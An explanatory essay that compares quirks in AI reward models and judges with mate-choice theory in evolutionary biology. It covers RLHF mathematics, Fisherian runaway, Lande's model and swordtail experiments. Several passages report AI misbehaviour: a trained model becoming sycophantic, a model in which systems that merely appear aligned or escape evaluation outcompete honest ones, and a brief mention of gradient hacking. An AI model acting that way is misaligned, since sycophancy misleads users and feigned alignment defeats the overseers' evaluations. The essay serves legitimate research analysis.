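# Evaluator quirks as selective pressure on trained AI systems

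## What the comparison with mate choice claims

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the company's chatbots' new habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins at odd moments to a training reward that gave higher scores to answers with creature words. OpenAI had designed the reward to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but the habit spread to conversations in which nobody had chosen that personality.

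Developers train AI models using judges that score or rank the models' outputs. A judge can be a person, a network that predicts what people will prefer, another AI model, or an ordinary computer program. Judges have quirks, which are systematic preferences for features that don't make an answer any better by the developers' intended standard, such as length or flattery. Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar situation for about a century. In many species, one sex chooses mates by tastes that look partly arbitrary, and the other sex evolves traits, called ornaments, that fit those tastes, sometimes in ways that greatly harm it. People who draw this comparison claim that what biologists know about choosers and ornaments also applies to judges and models, and that it can help predict which habits a model will pick up and whether those habits will stop growing.

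### Training against a judge

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and answers by drawing one from that distribution. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

For many tasks no program can say which response is right. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on this kind of training, gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish. People can usually say which of two answers they prefer long before they could write the better one, so developers sample several responses to the same prompt, ask a rater to pick, and repeat this over many prompts. They then fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual fitting rule, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the rater prefers the first response:

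$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the network until these probabilities match the raters' choices. Lambert points out that the single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the raters' culture and even the interface they used. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model cannot separate that preference from a judgement of quality.

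In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version for language models. Its reward model was a copy of the language model with a new output layer, and in one variant the researchers kept collecting samples from the policy as it changed and periodically retrained the reward model on them. Both are ways for a judge to depend on the model it judges.

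Developers rarely let the policy chase the score without restraint. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler). It takes the policy's own responses and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference. It is zero when nothing has changed, and $\beta$ sets its price. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) gives the solution in a form that rearranges to

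$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. So each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A small $\beta$ lets the score dominate. A response that the starting model could never have produced stays impossible whatever its score.

A judge can also shape outputs without changing the model's weights. In best-of-N selection, the model produces N responses and the judge keeps one. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) runs this as a knockout tournament among eight responses, with an AI judge deciding each pairing. Developers can then train a model on the winners, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) does to test whether a bias in the reward model passes into the policy. *Optimizing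 the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that the same basic failure can arise whether developers update weights, select outputs or revise a prompt, since all three methods optimise a signal that represents the task badly.

When answers can be checked, developers can replace the learned judge with a program that compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and assigns the reward accordingly. This reward doesn't depend on a rater's taste, but it reflects only what the program checks.

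### Choosers, ornaments and the mapping

Mate choice requires a chooser (in most species the female), a trait that varies among the candidates, and a preference that makes some values of the trait more successful than others. The peacock's tail worried Darwin because his theory seemed to imply that natural selection would remove a trait that makes an animal easier to catch and increases the food it needs. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he proposed that males use some such traits to fight one another, and that others persist because females prefer them. This left open why a preference for a trait with such disadvantages should itself survive. According to Memorial University's *Runaway Sexual Selection*, Ronald Fisher proposed in 1930 that if offspring inherit both the ornament and the preference, selection for one also increases the other until the disadvantages stop the process.

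| Mate choice | Training | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser | Judge | Yes |
| Ornament | Feature of the outputs, such as length or flattery | Yes |
| Rival males | Rival responses to one prompt | Mostly; one model produces them all |
| Survival cost of the ornament | KL penalty, or lost accuracy | **Doubtful** |
| Offspring inherit the ornament | A new model reuses the old one's weights or outputs | Partly; developers decide what to reuse |
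| Offspring inherit the preference as well | Developers build the judge from the model, or train it on the model's outputs | **Doubtful**; true of some set-ups only |

The KL penalty is a poor analogue of predation. It penalizes any move away from the starting model, including moves that make the policy more accurate. If developers use the finished model as the reference for the next round of training, the penalty no longer applies to the exaggeration from the last round, whereas a long tail reduces survival among the peacock's descendants in every generation. Lost accuracy is a closer analogue of reduced survival, but it limits exaggeration only if something in the training process measures accuracy.

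Fisher's argument depends on the last row. When a peahen picks a long-tailed mate, her offspring tend to inherit genes for the long tail together with genes for preferring it, regardless of which sex expresses them. A policy and a reward model are usually separate networks, and the reward model's preferences are not linked to the policy's behavior unless developers link them.

### Transfer and runaway

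Because of that gap in the mapping, two questions need separate treatment. One is transfer, or how a judge's quirk gets into the model. Transfer requires only an unchanging judge and enough training. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)* (Mattsson, 2025) describes the simplest case. When a judge chooses between two correct answers to a mathematics problem, the choice can't reinforce correctness, so it reinforces whatever else differs, perhaps brevity or an authoritative voice. A fixed preference of this kind can change a feature a great deal if it is applied strongly or repeatedly.

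The other question is runaway, in which the feature and the preference strengthen each other at an increasing rate. This requires the judge's preference for a feature to rise as the feature becomes more common in the outputs the judge learns from. The strength of that response is the coupling between judge and policy. Retraining the judge isn't enough to cause runaway, because fresh human labels, as used in the 2019 procedure, can correct the judge if the raters don't share the quirk or pick it up from the model. The goblins look like a case of transfer. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which answers containing the tic went into later training data, but it doesn't report that the reward signal favored goblins more strongly as they spread.

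### Who has made the comparison

The literature is thin, consisting mostly of a forum post, a three-page student abstract, a recent preprint and a blog post, alongside broader work that mentions sexual selection and AI as two examples of something more general. The broadest work, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), lists dozens of cases in which somebody pursues a goal through an imperfect measure and the pursuit pulls the measure away from the goal. In its table, the choosing sex regulates the displaying sex through a sexual signal, with mate fitness as the goal, and an AI system selects among strategies through an objective function. The two cases do share a structure, but that structure presupposes that the preference tracked something worthwhile to begin with. This describes a reward model well enough, but it leaves out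 the possibility that interested Fisher, in which a preference can persist without tracking anything beyond the attractiveness of one's sons.

In *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Ryan Kidd argues that runaway is not gradient hacking, a hypothetical failure in which a model that has acquired its own goals interferes with the training meant to shape it. His reason is that no agent in the peacock's history picks the long tail as a target and enforces it. He does see a parallel in path-dependence. Evolution and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps) both search locally, so a proxy that is easy to find and useful early on can become entrenched, and the search may never get back to a better solution, such as a smaller tail.

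Kidd's mapping differs from the one in the table. Kidd compares natural selection to the training algorithm, and sexual selection to an optimiser that has developed inside the system being trained, with no outside judge. Kidd also objects that gradient descent has no population. That objection is weaker against RLHF, where several responses to one prompt compete for probability.

A commenter under the post doubted that runaway makes sense at all. The commenter argued that if females most favour a tail of length 0.5 while survival favours 0, a female who wants successful sons should prefer a length between the two. The next generation's preference should then shrink, which is negative feedback. Kidd replied that larger tails might go on indicating fitness among the males that survive, or that a preference might overshoot for some generations by momentum. Neither reply relies on the inherited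 link between preference and tail length, which is the source of Fisher's positive feedback. Anyone who claims that runaway occurs in AI training likewise has to show where the positive feedback comes from.

There is some mathematical work on transfer. Mattsson models RLHF as a game between two model instances, each of which can behave in an aligned or misaligned way. When they differ, the aligned one receives $1-\epsilon$ and the other $\epsilon$, a small allowance for labelling mistakes. When both are aligned, they split one unit of reward into $a$ for the first and $b$ for the second, and when both are misaligned, they split it into $c$ and $d$. Each population of instances then shifts towards whichever behaviour earns more than its current average, a rule known as replicator dynamics. If the judge is roughly even-handed, both populations end up aligned. If the judge favours the second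 model so strongly that $a$ and $c$ both fall below $\epsilon$, Mattsson concludes that the first settles into misalignment and the second stays aligned. This happens because good behaviour then earns the first model less than the judge's mistakes do.

The payoffs support a slightly weaker conclusion. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $a = c = 0.05$, once the first model misbehaves, the second earns 0.9 by staying aligned and 0.95 by misbehaving too, so the split is not stable. The two populations circle around a mixture in which the first is aligned about 6% of the time. A stable split requires $a < \epsilon < c$. The disfavoured model does badly either way, so the warning about biased judges still holds. But this judge has a constant bias towards one contestant, not towards a feature of the answers, and Mattsson does not mention mate choice.

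The closest use so far is Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, which opens with long-tailed widowbirds and goes on to derive the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology, for reinforcement learning. Let $s$ be the amount of some trait in a response and $\omega$ the factor by which one training step multiplies that response's probability. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

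$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s]$$

The second term is zero for a trait that anyone can identify from the text alone, since a flattering response is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Only the covariance remains, so a trait spreads if the responses that carry it gain probability, whatever the reason.

To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, using prompts that included another person's suggested answer and a reward that depended only on correctness. When the suggestion was right half the time, one of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs did. The effect stayed near zero when suggestions were right 25% of the time or less. This pattern fits the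 sample question, which has four options, so copying beats random guessing only when suggestions are right more than 25% of the time. The equation's running total matched the measured change to within 0.016 on average across runs, but the equation accounts for changes after they happen and does not forecast them.

This result complicates the comparison more than it supports it, because the model became sycophantic even though its judge had no quirk. A habit in a finished model is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that some judge favored it. The widowbirds are also an awkward illustration. In the experiment that the paper cites, lengthening a male's tail was enough to raise his mating success, so females were selecting on the tail itself. Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, which the paper also discusses, are a better parallel, because he bred them only for tameness and they also developed floppy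 ears and spotted coats.

Other writers have considered market selection, in which customers do the choosing. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026), a post on an economics blog, argues that a model "reproduces" when it pleases its buyers, because revenue pays for the next generation. The post predicts that this will favour usefulness and also sycophancy, and calls the pressures relatively benign, except for those from military buyers who prize obedience. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, likewise argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models natural selection among AI systems under human control mathematically, is less reassuring. In its model, penalties for misbehaviour favour real compliance only within a certain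 range. Above that range, systems that merely appear aligned or escape evaluation do better, because honest systems still risk being wrongly penalised.

Marginal Revolution also says that AI has nothing comparable to the "cads incentive", in which a woman may have more descendants if she chooses an unfaithful man, because her sons will be unfaithful too. That seems right for human customers, whose tastes don't come from the chatbot they pay for. It is less clear for a reward model initialised from the policy, or an AI judge trained on text that earlier models wrote.

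## Theories of how mate preferences arise and run away

Biologists have several theories of where mate preferences come from, which differ on whether the preference is older than the ornament and whether it changes as the ornament spreads. Most of the models assume that females choose and males have ornaments, but the same reasoning applies where males choose.

### Tastes older than the ornament

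Natural selection shapes an animal's senses for tasks like finding food and avoiding predators, and this can leave the animal with a preference that no potential mate has yet exploited. Suppose the females of a fish species eat orange fruit and so approach anything orange. A male that happens to grow an orange spot will get more attention than his rivals, and the spot will spread. Biologists call this sensory bias, or pre-existing bias.

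*The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* (Frame and Servedio, 2012) repeats a distinction between two origins for such a bias. Natural selection may have favoured the response for another purpose, as in the fruit example, or the response may be an unselected side effect of how the animal's nervous system works.

A bias of this kind explains how a preference can exist before the ornament does, but not why the preference would then get stronger. Frame and Servedio studied this with a mathematical model in which males are blue or yellow, and the colour that stands out against the background attracts both predators and females. They added a gene that made females favour conspicuous males more strongly, without helping or harming the females. In a single population, the gene's frequency rose by no more than 0.0025 in 10,000 generations. One colour nearly always takes over, and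 once almost every male has it, a gene for stronger preference can't benefit from being associated with it. The gene spread only when two populations lived in habitats that favoured different colours and few animals moved between them. So a sensory bias acts much like a constant, and males evolve to fit it until the loss in survival balances the gain in matings.

### Fisher's argument

Fisher wanted to explain why a preference would grow. His argument runs roughly as follows:

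1. Some males have slightly longer tails and survive slightly better. Females that prefer them have healthier offspring, so the preference spreads a little.
2. Once many females share the preference, a long tail brings extra matings whether or not it still helps survival.
3. Females with the preference tend to mate with long-tailed males, so their sons and daughters tend to carry genes for both.
4. When long-tailed males father more offspring, they also spread the preference genes that they carry without expressing.
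5. The preference becomes stronger or more common, which makes a long tail more valuable, and the tail can grow well past the best length for survival.

Day (2000) notes in *Sexual selection and the evolution of costly female preferences* that T. H. Morgan suggested the idea as a joke in 1903.

The preference can spread even if it does nothing for the females who have it. In a teaching example from UC Santa Cruz, half the males have an ornament and half the females insist on it, while the other females mate at random. Ornamented males then average 3/2 matings and plain males 1/2. Suppose each animal carries one ornament gene and one preference gene, each in one of two versions, and offspring inherit each gene from either parent at random. If the two genes start out unassociated, after one generation 55% of offspring with the ornament version also have the preference version, compared with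 42% of those without the ornament version. The preference version is still at 50% overall, but after one more round of mating it reaches just over 51%, because ornamented males again mate more often and more of them carry it.

This association is called linkage disequilibrium. Mead and Arnold explain in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* (2004) that it arises even if the genes are on different chromosomes. It does depend on females choosing mates by the trait. In *Evolution of female multiple mating* (2014), Bocedi and Reid simulated females that mated at random with several males, whose sperm then competed. Biologists had long assumed that this process works like Fisher's. The genetic correlation between multiple mating and successful sperm was generally smaller than the one between preference and ornament, and it was too weak to make multiple mating evolve if multiple mating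 harmed females at all.

Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model uses one gene for the ornament and one for the preference. *The Fisher process of sexual selection with the coevolution of preference strength* (Xu, Lerch and Servedio, 2023) gives the condition for the ornament to spread in a version where all females have the preference. If a fraction $s$ of ornamented males die because of the ornament, and a female is $1+k$ times as likely to choose an ornamented male as a plain one, the ornament spreads when $k$ exceeds about $s/(1-s)$. For example, an ornament that kills a fifth of the males that have it spreads if females are more than 25% more likely to choose an ornamented male.

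Such a model can't produce a runaway because its ornament is either present or absent, so once every male has it, there is nothing left to exaggerate. To show that Fisher's runaway was mathematically possible, theorists needed a model in which both the ornament and the preference vary continuously.

### Lande's model

Lande (1981) published that model. It treats the ornament and the preference as quantities, like height, that depend on many genes. In Mead and Arnold's notation, the two averages change in each generation by

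$$\Delta \bar z = \tfrac{1}{2} G \beta, \qquad \Delta \bar y = \tfrac{1}{2} B \beta$$

- $\bar z$ is the average size of the ornament in males.
- $\bar y$ is the average preference in females. Depending on the version of the model, it measures the size they like best or how strongly they favour larger ornaments.
- $\beta$ is the total force of selection on the ornament, from survival and mating together. It is positive when males with larger ornaments leave more offspring.
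- $G$ is the genetic variance of the ornament, or how much males differ in it because of their genes.
- $B$ is the genetic covariance of ornament and preference, or how strongly genes for a larger ornament go together with genes for a stronger preference.
- The factor of ½ is there because only one sex expresses each trait.

The equation for preference has no term for direct selection on preference. Lande assumed that every female mates and that males contribute only sperm, so a female has the same number of offspring whichever males she prefers. Preference evolves only because $B$ links it to the ornament. This answers part of the LessWrong commenter's objection, since no direct selection pulls preference back towards shorter tails.

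Evolution stops when $\beta = 0$, meaning that the mating advantage of a larger ornament exactly offsets its survival cost. Many combinations satisfy this, because a stronger preference can sustain a more harmful ornament. On a graph with the ornament on the horizontal axis and the preference on the vertical axis, these combinations form a line of equilibria. A population that starts off the line moves along a path of slope $B/G$, since that is the ratio of the two changes. If the path is less steep than the line, the population reaches the line and stops. If it is steeper, the population moves away from the line at increasing speed. Runaway therefore requires

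$$\frac{B}{G} > \alpha + \varepsilon$$

where $\alpha + \varepsilon$ is the slope of the line. Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, define the two terms. If females always favour a larger ornament, $\alpha = 1/\omega^2$, where $\omega$ measures how far the ornament can depart from its best size for survival before males suffer much. If females have a favourite size, $\alpha = \nu^2/\omega^2$, where $\nu$ measures how much departure from the favourite they tolerate. The term $\varepsilon$ is 1 if that favourite is a fixed size, such as a 50-centimetre tail, and 0 otherwise, including when the favourite is some distance above the current average.

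Runaway is much harder when females prefer a fixed tail length, because they stop favouring longer tails once tails reach that length. Lande's condition for runaway then requires $B$ to be larger than $G$. In the 10,000-generation simulations of *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, the genetic values never met this condition in any run with this kind of preference.

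#### A worked example

The following is a simplified linear version, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Let the best ornament size for survival be 0, let $G = 1$, and let

$$\beta = \bar y - \frac{\bar z}{10}$$

So the preference pushes the ornament up, and survival pulls it down a tenth as strongly per unit. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* gives Lande's condition as $(B/G)\,b > c$, where $b$ and $c$ are the strengths of sexual and natural selection. Here $b = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, so the threshold is $B/G = 0.1$.

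In this version, $\beta$ is also the gap between the actual preference and the preference that would hold the ornament at its current size. Each generation, the actual preference rises by $\tfrac12 B\beta$ and the preference needed to hold the ornament steady rises by $\tfrac12(0.1)\beta$, so the gap changes by $\tfrac12(B - 0.1)\beta$. The table starts with no ornament and an average preference of 1.

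| $B$ | Gap from equilibrium, per generation | Ornament after 50 generations | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shrinks 5% | 9.2 | Stops at 10 |
| 0.05 | Shrinks 2.5% | 14.4 | Stops at 20 |
| 0.1 | Stays the same | 25 | Grows at a constant speed |
| 0.3 | Grows 10% | 582 | Grows faster and faster |

With $B = 0$ the preference never changes, and the ornament still grows to 10. With $B = 0.05$ the Fisher process operates. The preference doubles from 1 to 2, and the ornament grows twice as large as it would under a fixed preference, but then both stop. A runaway occurs only when $B$ is above 0.1.

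These cases would be hard to tell apart early on from the ornament's size alone. After ten generations it measures 4.0, 4.5 and 8.0 for $B$ of 0, 0.05 and 0.3. But its growth slows every generation in the first two cases and accelerates in the last. Real ornaments would not reach 582. The linear version leaves out the steep disadvantages of a very large ornament, and it holds $G$ and $B$ constant.

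Mead and Arnold think stable outcomes may be the most common in nature, because they require less extreme genetic values. Even when the outcome is stable, chance can move populations to different points on the line, and CSHL Press' *Evolution of Female Preferences* adds that where a population ends up depends on the females' arbitrary sensory biases.

The model is also symmetrical, so if the average preference starts at −1, the same equations shrink the ornament below its best size for survival. Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski (2013), in *Signaling efficacy drives the evolution of larger sexual ornaments by sexual selection*, point out that theory therefore predicts reduced ornaments as often as exaggerated ones, yet reduced ones are very rare. They argue that this is because larger ornaments work better as signals. If so, perception determines the direction of change even where the Fisher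 process produces much of the growth.

### What a cost of choosing does

Searching for the right mate takes time and energy and can expose a female to predators. Many biologists saw this as a serious problem for Fisher's theory. Day's model gives females a fitness loss of $bp^2$, where $p$ is the strength of preference and $b$ sets how quickly the loss grows with it. If nothing else is added to the model, the only equilibrium is no preference and no exaggeration, however small $b$ is.

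As CSHL Press explains, the population first moves to the line of equilibria, where selection on the ornament balances out. Even a slight disadvantage then matters because no other force is acting, and the population moves slowly along the line to whichever preference is best for the females themselves. The line of equilibria usually collapses to a single point.

The point need not be at zero, however. Day assumes that females lose the least fitness by mating at random. If their senses are tuned to orange food, they might lose less fitness by preferring orange males than by ignoring colour, and that difference would then maintain the preference.

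A costly preference can also survive if something keeps pushing the ornament away from its equilibrium. If mutations tend to damage the ornament, reducing its average size by $u$ per generation, selection keeps restoring it, and the genetic correlation restores some of the preference too. *Runaway sexual selection without genetic correlations* (Bailey and Moore, 2012) analyses a version in which the preference settles at $ua/2b$, where $a$ measures how strongly preference affects a male's mating success. The preference is stronger when mutation does more damage and weaker when choosing costs more. Day finds a similar effect when the best ornament size differs between places. Migrants keep local males away from the local best size, and selection on the males shifts the preference too. Females then prefer larger ornaments in some places and smaller ones in others, even if the average preference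 across the whole range is zero.

Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway sexual selection when female preferences are directly selected*, found that runaway is less likely when a preference lowers the female's fitness. It can still happen if the female's preference and the male's ornament are strongly enough correlated among mated pairs.

Some models in which ornaments and choosiness reduce fitness never settle. In one that Bailey and Moore extend, a small ornament barely reduces male survival and a large one reduces it greatly. The equilibria then form a curve that is nearly flat around zero and steep further out, with a slope of $12c\bar z^2/a$, where $c$ sets how strongly ornaments reduce survival. A population can run away when $B/G$ exceeds this slope, as it can when ornaments are small. As the ornaments grow, the slope rises above $B/G$ and the population settles on the steep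 part of the curve. Because choosing slightly reduces fitness, the preference then gradually weakens and the ornament shrinks, until the population is back on the flat part and can run away again. Mead and Arnold suggest that cycles like this might explain why related newts, jumping spiders and some birds have such varied ornaments.

### Wandering preferences

Lande's equations describe averages in a large population and leave out chance. Miller and Todd (1993), in *Evolutionary wanderlust*, simulated populations of 100 individuals, in which chance matters a lot. Each individual has two traits, which place it on a square map whose opposite edges join. It also has genes for a preference, which works like an arrow from its parent's traits to those of its ideal mate, perhaps one with larger antennae and greener wings. In every mating, one partner uses its arrow, the other prefers mates that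 resemble its own parent, and both have to accept.

In a run without natural selection, Miller and Todd started all the arrows pointing northeast. The population moved northeast for 50 generations, because individuals with traits further along the arrows found more mates. The arrows also tended to keep pointing the way the population was going. But random changes slowly turned them, and after 250 generations the population was heading west. Its speed stayed fairly constant throughout, so this coevolution wanders without the acceleration that defines runaway in Lande's model.

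With natural selection added and survival value highest in the southwest corner, the population went northeast for about a dozen generations before turning, and it took about 200 generations to reach the corner. At generation 226 the population was in the corner and the arrows also pointed southwest. By generation 378 the arrows pointed in all directions, by about generation 400 most pointed north, and by generation 450 the population had moved well away from the corner. When the arrows pointed southwest from the start, the population reached the corner within 50 generations but later left in the same way.

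The result depends partly on the minimum length Miller and Todd set for the arrows, which meant preferences could turn but never disappear. In Day's model, by contrast, a cost removes the preference entirely. The simulation does show that if a population keeps some directional preference, that preference can stop agreeing with survival even if the two agreed earlier.

### Ornaments as honest signals

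Another group of theories holds that females prefer ornaments because ornaments carry information. If healthier males grow brighter feathers, a female who chooses bright feathers has healthier offspring. Biologists call this the good genes theory.

The theory that bright feathers indicate health must explain why unhealthy males don't grow them too. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that an ornament is a reliable signal because it makes survival harder. Suppose a long tail reduces a strong male's chance of survival by 5% and a weak male's by 30%. If the tail's mating advantage outweighs the first reduction but not the second, only strong males gain by growing one. If the tail reduced every male's chance of survival equally, it would not be a reliable sign of strength.

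Mead and Arnold call it misleading to treat good genes and Fisher's process as rivals. Whenever females choose by a heritable ornament and their preferences are also heritable, the genetic correlation that Fisher described is likely to build up. The question is how much good genes add to it. Runaway can also happen in good genes models. A correlation between preference and ornament therefore doesn't show which theory is right. *Darwin Versus Wallace* notes that it could also occur where females gain good genes or direct benefits.

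The addition may be small because the benefit has to pass from the preference to the ornament and then to the offspring's overall fitness, and a weak effect at either step reduces the whole benefit. Selection also tends to use up the genetic differences that make choosing worthwhile. If every female picks the healthiest males, the next generation's males will differ less in their genes for health. Mutation can replenish those differences, particularly if the ornament depends on a male's general condition and therefore on many genes. Mead and Arnold report that available estimates suggest a small effect, but they don't regard the matter as settled. David Houle and Alexey Kondrashov have argued that females can evolve preferences specific enough to avoid direct harm to their own fitness, in which case even a weak benefit might be enough.

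The number of ornaments a species has is also some evidence of how they evolved. In models of the Fisher process, several ornaments can easily evolve together. When ornaments signal quality, the evolution of one can block the others. Mead and Arnold conclude that the many ornaments of birds that display in groups probably don't all signal quality.

### Resistance and escalation

In Fisher's theory, females become keener on the ornament as it grows. In 1998, Brett Holland and William Rice proposed chase-away selection, a form of antagonistic coevolution in which females can instead become less keen on an ornament as it grows.

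Chase-away selection begins with a pre-existing bias in females. A male trait exploits the bias and induces females to mate more often, or with worse males, than is good for them. Females who respond less to the trait then have more offspring, so resistance spreads. Because resistance weakens the trait's effect, males with a more extreme version do better, which in turn favours more resistance. The trait may become enormous even though the average female finds any given size of it less attractive than her ancestors did.

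Mead and Arnold describe models of this conflict in which a female's number of offspring at first rises with her number of mates and then falls. Some of these populations reach a balance between trait and resistance. In others, both keep increasing at a constant rate, and the population moves parallel to a line of equilibria that it never reaches. The constant rate is another difference from Fisher's runaway, which accelerates. Cycles can also occur under restricted conditions. Mead and Arnold suggest testing for the conflict by measuring whether females have fewer offspring once they exceed some number of mates.

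### Preferences that females learn

*Inferred Attractiveness* observes that the dominant models of mate choice assume females inherit their preferences genetically. But many animals adjust their preferences to what they encounter. Bailey and Moore added this to Lande's model using a coefficient $\Psi$, which measures how much a female's preference changes with the ornaments of the males around her. If meeting males with larger ornaments makes her more demanding, $\Psi$ is positive. If it makes her less choosy, $\Psi$ is negative. The change in average preference becomes

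$$\Delta \bar y = \tfrac{1}{2} B \beta + \Psi \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} G \beta$$

The new term is just the change in the average ornament multiplied by $\Psi$. As ornaments grow, females meet larger ones and their standards rise, with no need for any preference genes to spread. In the notation used above, the condition for runaway becomes

$$\frac{B}{G} + \Psi > \alpha$$

So runaway can occur with $B = 0$. In the worked example, a $\Psi$ of 0.3 without any genetic correlation gives the same 10% growth per generation as $B = 0.3$ did. A negative $\Psi$ makes runaway harder, because the genetic correlation has to be larger to compensate. $\Psi$ affects whether a population moves toward or away from the balanced combinations of ornament and preference, but it doesn't change which combinations are balanced.

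This also helps explain how the process starts, when the ornament has no mating advantage and is not yet genetically correlated with the preference. If long tails help males survive even slightly, tails lengthen, and a positive $\Psi$ raises the preference too. Bailey and Moore see a resemblance to Fisher's 1915 suggestion that mate choice first focused on "certain conspicuous points which readily attract attention".

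It is unclear how often $\Psi$ is large enough. In 2012 Bailey and Moore knew of only three estimates of $\Psi$ for sexual selection, and among populations of one field cricket it ranged from about −0.6 to 0.4. The model also assumes that each equal increase in the size of the ornaments around an animal raises its standard by the same amount, but an animal's capacity to become choosier presumably has limits.

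Mate-choice copying is a related kind of learning, in which a female prefers a male because she has seen other females choose him. Copying makes that male more successful, but it creates a taste for his ornament only if she generalises to other males who look like him. Some female fruit flies adopt the taste of the majority, and *Conformity in mate choice* describes this as the only clear example of conformity in mate choice in any animal.

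Copying can therefore spread an arbitrary preference and sustain it after its original cause is gone. If females see others choose red males and come to prefer exactly that shade, the population will settle on it. Runaway requires copiers to prefer males redder than the ones they saw chosen, so that the ornament keeps growing.

Runaway may not require a mate preference. *Runaway evolution from male-male competition* models signals that males use to intimidate each other and finds a similar condition for runaway, with rivals' aggression taking the place of female choice.

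### Which comes first

If females had a pre-existing bias, the preference is older than the ornament. Related species that never evolved the ornament should then often share the preference, and their females should respond to an artificial version of the ornament.

Chase-away selection starts in the same order, but after the ornament appears, the preference should weaken while the ornament keeps growing. Females from a population that has long had the ornament should therefore respond less to an ornament of a given size than females from a related population that never had it.

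According to the good genes theory, healthy and unhealthy males must differ visibly before females can benefit from attending to the difference. The trait comes first, perhaps only as a minor sign of condition, and females' preference for it and its exaggeration evolve later.

Fisher's theory is less definite about how the preference begins. A small survival advantage, a sensory bias or chance could start it. The trait and the preference should then change together, and closely related populations should differ in both. When the preference is learned, as in Bailey and Moore's model, it should follow the trait much more quickly, and females raised among males without the ornament should differ in preference from sisters raised among males with it.

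Knowing whether the preference or the trait came first would not settle whether there was a runaway. A preference that began as a taste for orange fruit can become genetically correlated with orange coloration once orange males exist. Whether the preference and the coloration then accelerate depends on $B/G$ and $\Psi$, which have to be measured separately.

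## Tests of the theories in animals and simulated receivers

Biologists can't observe how the first females responded to a new ornament, so they test living species and use their family tree to infer whether the preference or the ornament evolved first. Supporting the Fisher process requires different evidence, namely a genetic correlation between preference and ornament within a population.

### Swordtails and their relatives

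The best-known tests of pre-existing bias use *Xiphophorus*, a genus of small freshwater fish from Mexico and Central America. Male swordtails have a "sword", a long coloured extension of the lower tail fin, which males of the related platyfish lack.

*The Phylogenetic Distribution of a Female Preference* (Basolo, 1996) describes experiments with artificial swords attached to male platyfish. Each female chose between two males of her own species, one with a yellow sword with black stripes and the other with a transparent attachment of the same length, to control for the surgery and any effect on swimming. In each of two platyfish species, all six females preferred the male with the coloured sword. If females had no preference, all six in a species would choose the same type of male only about 3% of the time.

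Basolo sets three conditions for inferring a pre-existing bias:

- Females of a species that has the trait prefer it. Female green swordtails do prefer longer swords.
- The common ancestor of the group lacked the trait.
- Females also prefer the trait in a species whose ancestors never had it.

The platyfish meet the last condition only if none of their ancestors had swords. If their ancestors had swords and lost them, the females' preference could be left over from that time and might have evolved together with the sword, as in Fisher's theory.

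Later work weakened this part of the case. On the traditional family tree, platyfish branched off before swords evolved. In *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies*, Kang, Schartl and colleagues (2013) built a new tree from the DNA of all 26 known species. To estimate which ancestors had swords, they used maximum likelihood, which weighs possible histories by how probable they make the traits of living species. The results favoured a sworded ancestor for the whole genus, with support between 0.921 and 0.996 depending on what counted as a sword. A method that looks for the history with the fewest changes gave ambiguous answers, but no analysis favoured a swordless ancestor. Texas State University's *TXST researchers discover hybridization plays crucial role in evolution of Xiphophorus fish* reports that a study of all 26 genomes found frequent interbreeding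 between species, which makes any single tree harder to trust.

Basolo also tested a fish outside the genus. *Priapella olmecae* has no sword, and neither do the other species in its genus, so its common ancestor with the swordtails probably had none either. Of 14 *Priapella* females, 13 preferred males with artificial swords. In a separate test, 12 females, each with a different male, spent more time in courtship when the sword was longer. Ord (2026), in *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, adds that females of two species of molly, another related fish, preferred videos of their own males with a sword added digitally. Unless similar preferences evolved more than once, the preference is older than the sword. This conclusion depends on *Priapella* and the mollies, since the platyfish can't support it alone.

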